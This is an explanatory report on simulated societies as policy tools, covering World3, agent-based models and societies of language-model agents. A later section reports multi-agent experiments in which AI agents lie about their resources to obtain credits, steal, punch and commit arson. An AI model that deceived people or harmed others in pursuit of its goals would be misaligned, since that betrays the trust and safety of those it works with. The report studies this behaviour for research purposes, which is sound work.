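# Simulated AI societies as policy tools: what the history of computer world models teaches

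## What a simulated society is and what a policymaker can ask of it

A simulated society is a computer program that imitates how a population changes over time. A researcher sets the starting conditions, runs the program, then changes something and runs it again. Researchers have written such programs since the 1950s. The best known, World3, covered the population, industry, farming, resources and pollution of the whole planet, and it supplied the graphs for the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. Since 2023, researchers have also built simulated societies whose inhabitants are large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers propose testing laws, including laws about AI, on these artificial populations before trying them on real ones.

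Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, defends modelling by pointing out that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running an implicit model, with hidden assumptions whose consistency nobody has tested. Writing the model down lets other people repeat the result, and lets the modeller vary each uncertain number across its plausible range to find out which ones matter. Epstein thought policymakers would still need judgment, but that modelling makes their judgments "more considered". This is a good defence, but it depends on the assumptions being visible, and the three main methods of simulating a society differ a good deal in how visible their assumptions are.

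### One town, three methods

In an invented town of 10,000 adults, a company has started to deliver parcels by drone. Subscribers like the service but people under the flight paths don't, and the council is considering a limit on flights.

System dynamics, which the engineer Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s, ignores individual residents. It treats the town as a set of stocks, meaning quantities that accumulate, and flows, the rates at which those stocks fill and drain. Here one stock holds the subscribers, *U*, and another holds everyone else. Suppose that each subscriber talks to ten residents a month about the drones, and that each conversation with a non-subscriber has a one in twenty chance of winning that person over. The monthly flow from one stock to the other is then

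$$\text{new subscribers} = 10 \times 0.05 \times U \times \frac{10{,}000 - U}{10{,}000}$$

With 100 subscribers, about 50 people join each month. The rate peaks at 1,250 a month when half the town has joined, then falls to 450 by 9,000 subscribers, because most conversations now take place between people who already subscribe. Two feedback loops produce this rise and fall. Subscribers recruit more subscribers, but each recruit leaves fewer people to persuade.

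The result changes if the council starts drafting its limit when subscribers reach 1,000 and there is a six-month delay for drafting, hearings and a vote. When the equation is run continuously, the town has about 6,900 subscribers on the day of the vote. The limit would have annoyed a tenth of the adults when drafting began, but it now annoys two thirds of them, even though nobody in the model made a foolish decision. System dynamics is good at exposing this kind of problem, and World3 applied the same method with many more stocks.

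An agent-based model represents each resident of the town individually. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, list its ingredients as agents, an environment and the interactions between them. Each of the 10,000 residents gets an address, some friends and a few rules, such as subscribing once three friends have, and signing a petition if more than ten flights a day pass overhead. The environment contains the streets and the depot. The modeller writes no rules for the town as a whole, so any town-wide pattern results from the residents' separate choices. The model could show patterns that the equation above cannot represent, such as subscriptions clustering in a few close-knit streets while the noise falls on a district next to the depot where hardly anyone subscribes.

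In *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, Rahmandad and Sterman (2007) tested how much the extra detail changes the results by simulating a disease, which spreads much as word of mouth does, with both kinds of model. They took a standard epidemic model with four stocks (susceptible, exposed, infected and removed people) and rebuilt it with separate individuals under five patterns of contact, keeping the parameters the same. Tightly clustered contacts slowed the spread on average. Differences between individuals sped up the spread at first, because the best-connected people caught the disease early and passed it on, but reduced the total number of infections, because those people soon recovered or died. In some runs the epidemic never took off, which cannot happen in a model without chance events.

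Yet the gap between the two methods was often small compared with the variation that chance alone caused from run to run. Agent models need more computing, which leaves less room for sensitivity tests (changing one assumption at a time to see whether the conclusion survives), and it is harder to work out why they behave as they do. Modelling individuals also takes time that could be spent on including a wider range of factors, so a modeller may track every person separately and still take birth and death rates as given.

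With LLM agents, a language model replaces the hand-written rules. The program gives the model a short description of a resident, such as a retired nurse who lives two streets from the depot and sleeps badly, along with the day's events, and the model writes what she does. She may subscribe, complain to a neighbour, or propose to the council that drones fly only after nine in the morning, an option no modeller had listed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two differences from older agents, which exchanged abstract signals instead of ordinary language and had almost no background knowledge of the world.

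These methods can also be combined. *Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Ghaffarzadegan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023), written for *System Dynamics Review*, a journal in Forrester's field, joins a conventional model of who interacts with whom to a language model that makes each person's decisions. Its example is a company where a norm spreads as workers choose between a blue shirt and a green one. The researchers deliberately kept the example simple for teaching, and tested how much the results changed when they varied the prompt, the text that instructs the language model.

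That check matters because Epstein's defence is weaker here. Anyone can read the petition rule, or read the drone equation and dispute the one in twenty. But whatever makes the simulated nurse complain lies in the billions of numerical weights of a trained network, together with the wording of her description, so part of the model is implicit again. *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, measured the effects of wording and model choice in a simulated epidemic whose agents decide each day whether to stay at home. Synonyms and changes of name made no statistical difference to the epidemic, but other small changes of wording did. In most of the 21 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an agent's personal traits pushed its behaviour in the same direction, but the strength of the effect varied several-fold.

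In this history, "world model" always means a computer model of global society, such as World3. Machine-learning researchers use the term differently. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as, at its core, a learned predictor that takes the present state of an environment and an action and produces the next state, as when a robot estimates where a block will end up if it pushes it. Computer-vision researchers often apply the term to video generators. Some of the work that Chu and colleagues cover uses language models to simulate social settings, which brings the machine-learning meaning confusingly close to the one used here.

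### Four things the council might want

How good the town's model has to be depends on what the council wants it for. Most arguments about simulations go wrong because people confuse forecasts with scenarios. "There will be 6,900 subscribers in June" is a forecast, a claim about the future that can turn out wrong. "If word of mouth goes on at this rate and nothing else changes, there will be 6,900 subscribers in June" is a scenario. If the company doubles its price in March and fewer people subscribe, the forecast is wrong but the scenario isn't, because its condition wasn't met. However, the council learns very little from a scenario until someone gives a reason to believe the condition. A scenario also becomes a forecast when newspapers report it without the condition, as happened with World3.

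**A forecast** demands the most of a model. The model has to predict repeatedly, to an accuracy set in advance, outcomes that its builders did not know, and it should do better than a simple guess. Matching the past is weak evidence, because a modeller who knows the answer can keep adjusting the model until it fits. The usual remedy is a backtest, which scores the model on past cases with the outcomes withheld, but a language model's training text may have included those outcomes. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) lists what analysts need to foresee before a rule exists: whether it will pass, whom it will affect, and which groups will gain or lose. Understanding a process does not guarantee that anyone can forecast it. Epstein's example is plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but does not let anyone predict when the next one will come.

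**A comparison of policies** is easier in one respect. If the council only wants to know whether a cap on flights does better than a noise fee, errors that affect both options equally cancel out. But the model must respond to each policy as the town would, and a good fit to past data does not establish that. Rahmandad and Sterman tested this by treating their agent simulations as the real world and fitting the four-stock model to them. On average, the fitted curves matched the simulations closely under every pattern of contact. But where contacts were clustered or people differed, the estimated parameters were biased, and the close match did not mean that the two models would respond alike to an intervention.

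They also recount a dispute over how to respond to a smallpox attack. In 2002 Kaplan, Craft and Wein used a stock-and-flow model of an attack on a large city and concluded that vaccinating everybody would save far more people than tracing and vaccinating contacts. Two teams with agent-based models preferred tracing, and a third favoured a hybrid. The simulated populations ranged from 800 to 10 million. Kaplan and Wein later put one rival team's numbers into their own model and closely reproduced that team's results, so they attributed the disagreement to the inputs rather than the method. A council that had commissioned any one of these models would have received a confident ranking of the options. It needs a ranking that holds up when the modeller changes each doubtful assumption, preferably with evidence from towns that have tried one of the options.

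LLM agents make comparisons harder in another way. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, observe that many real interventions act through incentives, institutional rules or what people get to see, and that a simulation consisting only of agents in conversation may have no way to represent these except as instructions in the prompt. A noise fee, for example, works by changing what people pay, but the residents in such a simulation would be reacting to a sentence about the fee.

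**A search for overlooked consequences** can use a weaker model but depends more on the people reading its output. One run in which the company moves its depot a hundred metres over the town boundary, out of the council's reach, is useful even if the model is poor, because the council's staff can check the idea with a map and a lawyer. The program has to produce varied runs and a record the staff can follow. Epstein's sixteen reasons to model other than prediction include two that are close to this, discovering new questions and bracketing outcomes within plausible ranges. LLM agents look well suited to the job, since they can do things that nobody coded. But Li and Tao caution that a model playing a thinly described person tends to fill the gaps with familiar stereotypes, so the search may return what everybody expected anyway. An empty result also means little, because a hundred runs without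 sabotage may only show that the agents are better behaved than the townspeople.

**A persuasive illustration** needs no data about the town. The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, from around 1970. His simulated households wanted only about 30 per cent of their neighbours to be like themselves, yet sharp segregation followed. This disproved the assumption that such a pattern must come from strong prejudice, but it did not show what had caused segregation in any actual city. An illustration has to be clear and labelled as an illustration, and its result should not depend on one unusual setting. The six-month delay above is only an illustration. LLM societies are so vivid that readers can easily forget the label. The nurse's speech about her lost sleep would sway a council meeting more than any equation, whether or not a real nurse would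 ever make it. Concordia, a software library for building LLM societies, includes a simulated small-town election among its examples. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), which introduced the library, says that such a model is useful only given "some reason to trust" that its results carry over to human life.

### Stand-ins, and agents studied as themselves

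So far, every simulated resident has represented a person. In this stand-in use, LLM agents take the place of people, firms or governments, and the results are useful only if the agents decide as the real ones would. Li and Tao object that developers mostly train and test agents to stay in character and sound plausible. An agent can produce a convincing transcript through an entirely wrong decision process, and the mistake shows only when incentives change, which is the situation a policymaker wants to study.

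In direct use, researchers put AI agents together to study how AI agents behave as a group, and the agents don't represent anyone. For *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, where agents lose capability if they fail to maintain their resources and can pass binding proposals with 70 per cent of the vote. They ran five copies of it for 15 days with identical roles and starting conditions. Four copies each used a single company's model, from Anthropic, xAI, Google or OpenAI, and the fifth mixed them. The outcomes ranged from stable, deliberative self-government to the collapse of the entire population, and agents running on the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than in the single-model towns. Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety analysis should examine the whole deployed system, meaning the agents,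 their surroundings and the feedback between them. One town per condition is weak evidence for ranking the models, since a second run might have gone differently, and the towns also took in live news and weather. The experiment is much stronger evidence that tests of a single agent can miss something.

AI governance needs both uses. A regulator drafting a rule for AI purchasing agents has to anticipate how firms will comply with it or get around it and how customers will respond, which are questions about people and organisations. The regulator also has to anticipate what happens when thousands of agents from competing vendors meet in one market, and no human population can stand in for those agents. The drone town would also need both uses once the company's dispatching software began to bargain over landing times with residents' household assistants.

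The two uses need different checks and can require opposite design choices. Making agents more human improves a simulation of residents but makes a simulation of household assistants less accurate, because those agents should run on the same models, instructions and tools as the assistants people actually deploy. Results from direct use may also become outdated quickly, because a vendor can replace the underlying model. Readers can easily confuse the two uses. The collapse of an Emergence World population is evidence about those agents in that setting, but it is almost no help to a political scientist studying why human democracies fail.

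### What "legitimately inform" means

Using a simulation to inform a decision can be legitimate in two largely unrelated senses. The first is evidential, and requires that the result deserve belief for the purpose at hand. The second requires that the people affected by the decision can find out who commissioned the simulation and what it assumed, and can contest it.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, show that an accurate simulation can still be used for harm. A model of how immigrant communities respond to policy could help a government design better housing and health services. It could also help a hostile government find the most effective strategy for deportation, and greater accuracy would make that worse. They also worry that simulations will displace political argument. Whether cheap parcels for most of the drone town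 outweigh quiet for the district by the depot is a dispute about values, and a council that presents a model run as the answer makes that dispute hard for most residents to follow. Luo and colleagues therefore want conditions on use as well as on accuracy, including the participation of the people being simulated. Openness is not enough without accuracy, since a council might publish every assumption, invite every resident to comment, and still be relying on a model that predicts no better than chance.

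Simulated societies are hard to test because nobody can observe the town that would have existed under the policy the council rejected. The history of earlier models is therefore useful. The world models of the 1970s have been through half a century of criticism, official use and comparison with events, while LLM societies have had about three years. This report examines under what conditions simulated societies can legitimately inform the governance of AI, in both senses of the word, and which failures of assumption, communication and validation in the older models are already appearing in the newer ones.

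## How the first world models were built

The Club of Rome, a private group, commissioned the first computer models of the whole world. It grew out of a meeting in Rome in April 1968, when thirty scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants from ten countries gathered at the urging of Aurelio Peccei, an Italian manager with ties to Fiat and Olivetti. The group wanted to understand how the world's large problems, such as poverty, pollution and inflation, affect one another, well before it had a method for studying them. By 1972 it had about seventy members of twenty-five nationalities, none of them in public office, according to Meadows, Meadows and colleagues in *The Limits to Growth*.

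The Club first turned to one of its founders, the economist Hasan Ozbekhan. The historian Uekötter (2012) writes in *How To Rock the World. Limits to Growth and its Impact* that Ozbekhan's proposal met with criticism and that he stepped down. According to the Club of Rome's *A seed planted for the planet*, he never delivered a workable approach. In 1970 the executive committee invited Jay Forrester to a meeting in Bern. Forrester was already famous as an engineer, having invented the addressing system for digital computer memory (Kleiner, *Jay Forrester’s Shock to the System*). He told the committee that he could model global development with system dynamics. That July, Club members spent two weeks at MIT learning how.

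The Volkswagen Foundation funded the project. The Club of Rome (2026) puts the grant, which the Hannover professor Eduard Pestel secured in July 1970, at $200,000. Uekötter puts it at a little under a million Deutschmarks, which was somewhat more at the exchange rate of the time. The foundation's referees had doubts about the method, the likely results and the project's director, Dennis Meadows, a student of Forrester's who was only thirty when the book came out. His team of seventeen came from six countries and finished in fifteen months according to Uekötter, or two years according to the Club. Either is quick for a model of the whole world, and was possible because Forrester had already drafted one.

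### Forrester's case for explicit models

Forrester prepared that draft, which became known as World2, for the July meeting and published it in his 1971 book *World Dynamics*. In October 1970 he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, and he later expanded the testimony into a general defence of modelling in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971). Like Epstein 37 years later, he started from the point that people already run models in their heads, so they can only choose which model to use. On his account, a legislator's mental picture of how cities work is incomplete, shifts during a conversation, and differs from the next legislator's without either of them noticing.

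Forrester also thought people were usually right about the parts of a system and wrong about what the parts do together. His evidence came from consulting for troubled companies. His team asked managers what they were doing and why, put the stated policies into a computer model, and often found that those policies were enough to cause the trouble. The managers responded to the trouble by applying the same policies more strongly.

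Jay Forrester had reached a similar conclusion about cities, working with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston. In their model, cheap housing in a declining district attracts more poor people than the district has jobs for. Living standards fall until people stop arriving, so a programme that builds more cheap housing makes the district poorer.

Forrester was right that once someone has written the assumptions down, a computer can reliably work out their consequences, which people can't do in their heads for a dozen interlocking loops. But the housing result depends on an assumption about why poor families move, which computing can't check. Forrester conceded that a modeller's hypotheses might at first be no better than anyone's intuition, but he expected them to improve because other people could see them and object. He was also unusually relaxed about data. He did not derive his models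 statistically from historical series, and he thought the main problem was that people couldn't see the consequences of what they already knew. So an explicit model is easier to criticise than a mental one, but until someone has criticised it, there is little reason to think it more accurate.

World2 has five stocks: population, capital, natural resources, pollution, and the fraction of capital devoted to farming. The simulation starts in 1900, and Forrester adjusted it until its curves matched conditions in 1970. Some of the links between variables were plainly guesses. For instance, he assumed that the death rate would double if pollution reached 20 times its 1970 level and rise tenfold at 60 times.

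In the basic run, industry gradually declined as resources ran down, and population peaked around 2020 and then fell. Forrester then cut resource use by 75 per cent from 1970 onwards, as if technology had solved the shortage. Industry kept growing until it caused a pollution crisis, and population fell to a sixth of its peak within 20 years. In a later run, halving the pollution from each unit of industry delayed the crash by 20 years, and the population grew a quarter larger before collapsing.

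He also found settings that avoided a crash. They combined large cuts in birth rates, pollution and resource use with cuts of 40 per cent in the rate of investment and 20 per cent in food production. He doubted that anybody would accept the last two without years of argument.

### The five sectors of World3

Meadows's team built World3 to check and extend World2. They consulted specialists and the literature in fields such as demography, agronomy and geology, and drew a diagram of the feedback loops. They then assigned numbers to each link, ran the model, varied the numbers to see which ones mattered, and tested policies. The finished model has about a hundred causal links, but it treats the world as a single population with no countries, trade or migration, and leaves inequality implicit in the averages.

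In the model, more food, better health services and less pollution lower the death rate. Fertility depends on how many children couples want and how well they can control births, and both change with industrial growth, after a delay. Age structure adds another delay, because a young population keeps growing for up to 70 years after couples start having only enough children to replace themselves.

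Industrial capital, meaning factories and machines, grows through investment and shrinks as it wears out. Its output goes into more factories, service capital (schools, hospitals) and farm capital (tractors, fertiliser, irrigation). Food production depends on the area of cultivated land and the yield per hectare. A food shortage sets off two loops, one that raises the death rate and another that moves investment from industry to farming.

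Pollution means a single class of long-lasting, globally spread pollutants such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides. Industry and farming add to it, and after a delay it reduces harvests and shortens lives. The fifth sector is nonrenewable resources, which the team treated as one stock of all minerals and fuels.

The quality of the data varied from link to link in the model, as Meadows and colleagues openly acknowledged. For resource use per person, they had figures on steel consumption in many countries in 1968 and on past copper and steel use in the United States. Both suggested that use climbs steeply as a society industrialises and then levels off, and the team assumed that the rest of the world would follow the American curve.

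Family size was harder to model. Birth rates are lower in richer countries, and surveys in seventeen countries showed that fewer people in the richer ones wanted four or more children. But comparing countries at one moment is weak evidence of how births in any one of them will change as it gets richer, and the builders admitted they could not conclude that income itself lowers births.

The modelers had almost no data on how global pollution affects length of life. They drew several plausible curves, tried each in the model, and found that the overall pattern stayed the same. They chose a curve in which ten times the then-current level of pollution does almost no harm and a hundred times does a great deal. This is a reasonable way to handle a single unknown, but it doesn't show what happens if several guesses are wrong in the same direction, which critics soon tested.

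### Why the model overshoots

The resource sector drives the best-known result, and its core fits in one line. As miners exhaust the rich and accessible deposits, they need more machinery to extract each remaining tonne. World3 represents this as a share *f* of industrial capital that is tied up in obtaining resources and can't make anything else. Let *v* be the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year, *s* the share of output that goes back into new capital, and *L* the number of years that capital lasts. Then

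$$\text{growth rate of capital} = \frac{s(1-f)}{v} - \frac{1}{L}$$

The first term is new investment and the second is wear. With illustrative values of *s* = 0.30, *v* = 3 and *L* = 15, the capital stock grows by 2.8 per cent a year when extraction ties up 5 per cent of capital. When it ties up a third, new investment only replaces what wears out, so growth stops. When it ties up half, the stock shrinks by 1.7 per cent a year.

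A simple model that links *f* to the stock shows the overshoot. In this model, the stock would last 250 years at the initial rate of use, the figure Meadows and colleagues assumed for 1970. Resource use rises and falls with usable output, and *f* stays at 5 per cent until half the stock is gone, then climbs in a straight line towards 100 per cent as the rest runs out. These rules are much simpler than World3's, but they produce the same kind of curve.

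| Year | Stock remaining | Capital tied up in extraction (*f*) | Capital (start = 1) | Usable output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 53 | 50% | 5% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 62 | 35% | 33% | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 70 | 26% | 50% | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 12% | 77% | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Extraction costs stay constant for 53 years, so there is no warning. Usable output then starts to fall, but the capital stock keeps growing for nine more years because investment, though shrinking, still exceeds wear. By the time capital peaks, output is already a fifth below its maximum. After that, the economy can't replace its machinery because so much of it is working in the mines. The resource stock would have lasted 250 years at the initial rate of extraction, but nearly nine tenths of it is gone after a century.

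Doubling the stock of resources delays the decline by only about 20 years, to year 74, because by then the economy is almost twice as large and uses up the extra resources quickly.

In World3, industrial decline also harms farms, which depend on industry for fertiliser and machinery, and hospitals, which depend on it for equipment. Population keeps rising for a while because it responds with a delay, and then food shortages and failing health services push up the death rate.

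This sector makes two questionable assumptions. It treats every resource as one stock, which is optimistic because any mineral can replace any other at no cost, but pessimistic because the total is fixed in advance. It also holds *v* constant however much capital accumulates, which Donella Meadows, a biophysicist and the book's lead author, listed in 1982 among the structural assumptions she found most dubious.

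Meadows and colleagues report that the model's curves generally agree with the record from 1900 to 1970. But in the model about 95 per cent of the 1900 resource stock still remained in 1970, so extraction was still cheap. The record therefore could not test the rise in extraction costs that causes the collapse, and a modeller who believed that these costs would never rise could have matched the same history just as well.

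### The reference run and its variations

The 1972 book calls the run that continues past trends and policies the "standard run". The builders left the vertical scales off its graph to keep attention on the shapes of the curves. The numbers are in their 1974 technical volume, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*, which calls it the "reference run". In this run, world population reaches 6 billion in 2000, peaks at 7 billion in 2030 and then falls as the death rate rises. Industrial output per person peaks in 2015 at about $375 a year in the prices of the time, as does food per person in the same year. Pollution keeps rising until 2035, when it is eleven times its level in the 1970s.

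Meadows and colleagues then tried to rescue the system with technology, mostly by changing the model's numbers from 1975.

| Change to the reference run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resource stock | Pollution |
| The same, with recycling that cuts the need for new resources to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage, once farmland runs out |
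| The same, with farm yields doubled | Pollution |
| Perfect voluntary birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, a decade or two later |
| All of these together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution at once, before 2100 |

The list is weaker evidence that technology can't help than it looks, because much of the result comes from how the builders represented technology. They modelled each improvement as a single step. If pollution per unit of output is cut to a quarter, an economy growing at 2.8 per cent a year cancels the gain in 49 years by quadrupling in size. This happens in the run with doubled yields, where industry grows to four times its size and pollution returns to the danger level. A technology that kept improving by a few per cent a year could keep pace with growth, but none of these runs includes one. Critics later made that change and ran the model again.

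The builders concluded instead that policy should act on growth itself. Holding births equal to deaths from 1975 was not enough, because capital kept growing and the resource stock still collapsed. Holding capital constant as well, from 1985, prevented the crash, though resource shortages still caused a slow decline. The simple economy above shows why constant capital helps. If output stayed at its starting level, the first half of the stock would last 125 years instead of 53. If each unit of output also needed only a quarter as much of the resource, that half would last 500 years.

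The run called "Stabilized World Model I" combines both limits with recycling, pollution control, longer-lasting machinery, better soil care, and a shift of spending towards food and services. Population settles slightly above its 1970s level, and average life expectancy is nearly 70. Each person has more than twice as much food as in 1970. Average income is about $1,800, three times the world average at the time and half the American average.

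A second version drops the most unrealistic rule, the instant balancing of births and deaths, and assumes that couples want two children and have perfect birth control. Population grows much larger and living standards are lower, but the system remains stable. When the builders delay the same policies from 1975 to 2000, the system does not remain stable. In those 25 years, the simulated world uses about as many resources as it would have used from 1975 to 2100 if the policies had started in 1975.

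### What the builders claimed for it

Meadows and colleagues described their model as "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished", and said they wanted to learn only its broad behaviour. They compared this to predicting that a ball thrown in the air will rise, slow down and fall. Predicting exactly where it will land takes detailed measurements, which they did not have for the world. They could not forecast the population of the United States or the output of Brazil, and they wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". They considered the model valid only for the part of each graph before the collapse begins, because they thought people would behave differently once incomes were falling.

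The team also acknowledged that calling one run better than another brings in the preferences of the modeller or the audience. They said they preferred a world that doesn't collapse and that meets everyone's basic material needs. Their model could show that such a world was physically possible, but not how to get there.

Other passages in *The Limits to Growth* are much bolder. Assuming no major change in the present system, the modelers wrote, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". They justified their confidence by saying that they had chosen the most optimistic estimate wherever they were in doubt, and that the structure of the loops matters far more than the exact numbers. This is still a scenario, since it depends on a condition. But they added that collapse followed under every assumption they had tested, short of deliberate limits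 on growth. Ruling out other outcomes in this way brought the scenario closer to a forecast, and the strength of the claim then depended on whether they had tested the right assumptions.

The sponsors wanted a warning. The Club's executive committee wrote in the book's closing commentary that its aim was to alert people to a possible crisis in time to prevent it. The historian Seefried (2011), in *Towards The Limits to Growth?*, also reads the book as an attempt to stir up public opinion to prevent the disaster. This makes the model's accuracy harder to judge, because if people heed the warning and prevent the crisis, the forecast will look mistaken.

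The committee had presented the findings at meetings in Moscow and Rio de Janeiro in the summer of 1971, and had sent a draft to about forty readers, most of them Club members. Those readers raised several objections that would come up again after publication: the model was too aggregated, gave too little credit to technology and undiscovered minerals, and left out social values. The committee agreed that the model left out social values, but replied that new technology and new deposits would probably only delay the crisis. *The Limits to Growth*, which went on sale in March 1972, included these exchanges but not the equations, so readers could not yet inspect the assumptions that its introduction, echoing Forrester, called open to all. The full technical volume followed two years later.

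## How societies of language-model agents are built

A society of language-model agents has few equations. Its central program asks a language model what each inhabitant does next and records the answers in a shared description of their world. *Generative Agents*, by Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), set the pattern with Smallville, a town in the style of the computer game *The Sims*. ChatGPT played each of the town's 25 residents from a one-paragraph description, according to the newsletter of the language researcher Sebastian Ruder.

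### One turn

Suppose the retired nurse in the drone town is an agent of this kind. At eight in the morning, the program starts her turn with a persona prompt, a short description of the person the model should play. It then adds an observation of her surroundings, such as the weather, the neighbour at the gate and the three drones that have passed since six.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to supply her past as well. It keeps a log of everything she has seen, said and done. The whole log would soon grow too long for the prompt, so the program retrieves only the entries that seem relevant now, such as last week's quarrel with the depot manager, and leaves out yesterday's breakfast.

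The program also periodically prompts the model to reflect, which means drawing a general conclusion from a batch of memories, such as that the council ignores letters. The program adds this conclusion to the log as a new memory and can retrieve it weeks later as if it were something she had observed, so one bad inference early on may affect everything she does afterwards.

The model then chooses the agent's action. In many recent simulations it must pick from a list of tools, such as walking somewhere, sending a message or casting a vote, and the program checks whether the agent may use that tool in its current location. If the agent files a complaint, the program records it in the shared environment, sends a message to the clerk and adds a memory for a neighbour who overheard, before giving the neighbour a turn.

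Park and colleagues tested whether this produced believable behaviour and concluded that it did. Believability is a sensible test for characters in a game, which is how they presented the town, but it is too weak for a council's purposes.

### What the designer decides beforehand

The loop is much the same across simulations. The simulations differ in the model, the prompt, the available actions, what an agent needs to survive, and what the designers count at the end.

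Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a world small enough to show all of these choices at work. Five agents, each running on a different small model, live through 30 simulated days. Each day an agent can attempt a job, give energy to another agent, or idle. The jobs are multiple-choice exam questions that pay 200, 500 or 800 units of energy for a right answer. Thinking costs energy too:

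$$\text{cost} = 0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the agent generates, and *S* is the size of its model in billions of parameters. An agent with a model of size 4 uses 60 units to generate 2,000 tokens, and one with a model of size 9 uses 90. An agent that runs out of units shuts down until somebody donates more.

Hansen and colleagues then changed one sentence of the prompt. Some groups had the goal of maximising their own energy, and others the total energy of all agents. With the shared goal, agents began donating energy to revive those that had shut down, sometimes shutting themselves down in the process, and they divided the jobs differently. This is hardly a discovery about cooperation, because the agents roughly followed the instruction. Other results depended less on the wording. The larger models spent more energy than they earned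 even after the researchers removed the size penalty, and agents rarely chose sabotage when it was an option.

### Five towns that differ in one respect

Emergence World, which Akkil and colleagues built at the company Emergence AI, runs the same kind of loop for much longer. Each of its towns ran for 15 real days, while Smallville covered at most seven simulated ones. Each town has ten agents, and many of their tools work only in certain places, so an agent has to be at the town hall to vote and at the library to do research. An agent's energy drains constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging takes credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more at regular contests by persuading the others that its recent work deserves a grant.

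Any agent can propose a law. A law passes with 70 per cent of the vote, so in a town of ten the proposer needs six other votes. An administrator, a language model that the residents cannot see, then carries out the law by amending the constitution, adding a tool or removing a resident.

The towns differed only in the model that played the characters. The crime totals below come from Akkil and colleagues' post on the company's website, and the rest comes from their paper.

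| Model playing the residents | Alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead in about four days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 | 0 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 12 |

A crime here is a successful punch, theft or act of arson. Agents die only when their energy runs out or the town votes to remove them, so the Gemini town could be very violent without losing anyone. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but died because they neglected the chores that would have kept them alive. The mixed town's reported total of 352 crimes is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

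The agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour, and added 32 articles to the constitution. Akkil and colleagues treat 55 to 85 per cent as a healthy share of yes votes, so by their scale this town was rubber-stamping. The voting rule may also have hidden some dissent. A proposal passes automatically once six agents besides the proposer vote yes, so the last three agents may never vote. But every town had that rule, so it can't explain why yes votes were so much more common in the Claude town than in the others.

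The town with a crime count of zero also had the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent claimed to have no credits left and begged for one when the ledger showed that it still had some. The rules prohibited deception, theft and violence, but the crime count covers only acts that an agent performs with a dedicated tool. To find the lies, Akkil and colleagues had another language model read every logged action and flag suspected lies, which they then checked against the records. They confirmed only 12 of the 28 lies flagged in the mixed town, and some of the others were true reports of theft and arson.

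The prompts make the crime figures harder to interpret. Each agent has a need called Influence, which it can replenish by writing blog posts, getting laws passed, or asserting "social dominance" through physical acts, of which punching is the first listed. The next sentence describes physical violence as criminal. The agent that serves as conflict mediator is instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and physical confrontation is one of the suggested means. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas.

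The crime counts therefore measure how each model handles conflicting instructions, which is useful to know about software that companies will deploy under conflicting goals. They are much weaker evidence that a model turns to crime unprompted. The Claude town does show that the prompt didn't force agents to punch.

The mixed town was meant to test whether agents pick up habits from their neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with each other, and in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no violations when they lived only with each other, and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift".

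Both changes have simpler explanations. Grok played only three of the ten characters in the mixed town, so the two towns differed in which characters Grok played as well as in which models it lived alongside. All three Claude violations came from one agent, Kade. After a neighbour burned down its home twice, Kade threatened the neighbour once and robbed it twice. No agent in the all-Claude town burned down a house, so we don't know whether a Claude agent there would have done the same. The experiment still shows that a model's record in one population is a poor guide to its record in another.

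Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models. They ran each configuration several times and report that the broad outcome stayed the same but the numbers varied. They show only one run per town, which they considered representative, and released logs only for those runs, so readers can't tell whether another Gemini town had 300 crimes or 1,200. All the towns had the same ten characters over the same 15 days, so the results don't show how a town of a hundred would behave.

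The experiment used the vendors' cheaper models because running ten agents with 120 tools for two weeks is expensive. The flagship models might have behaved differently. The models were also only roughly comparable across vendors, since Anthropic sells a smaller model than Sonnet and the Grok model ran without extended reasoning. Akkil and colleagues also concede that votes and punches are imperfect proxies for governance and crime.

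### Firms that can buy insurance

Emergence World studies AI agents themselves. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) use agents to represent companies in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, an AI governance study of whether more firms would adopt AI if they could insure themselves against its mistakes.

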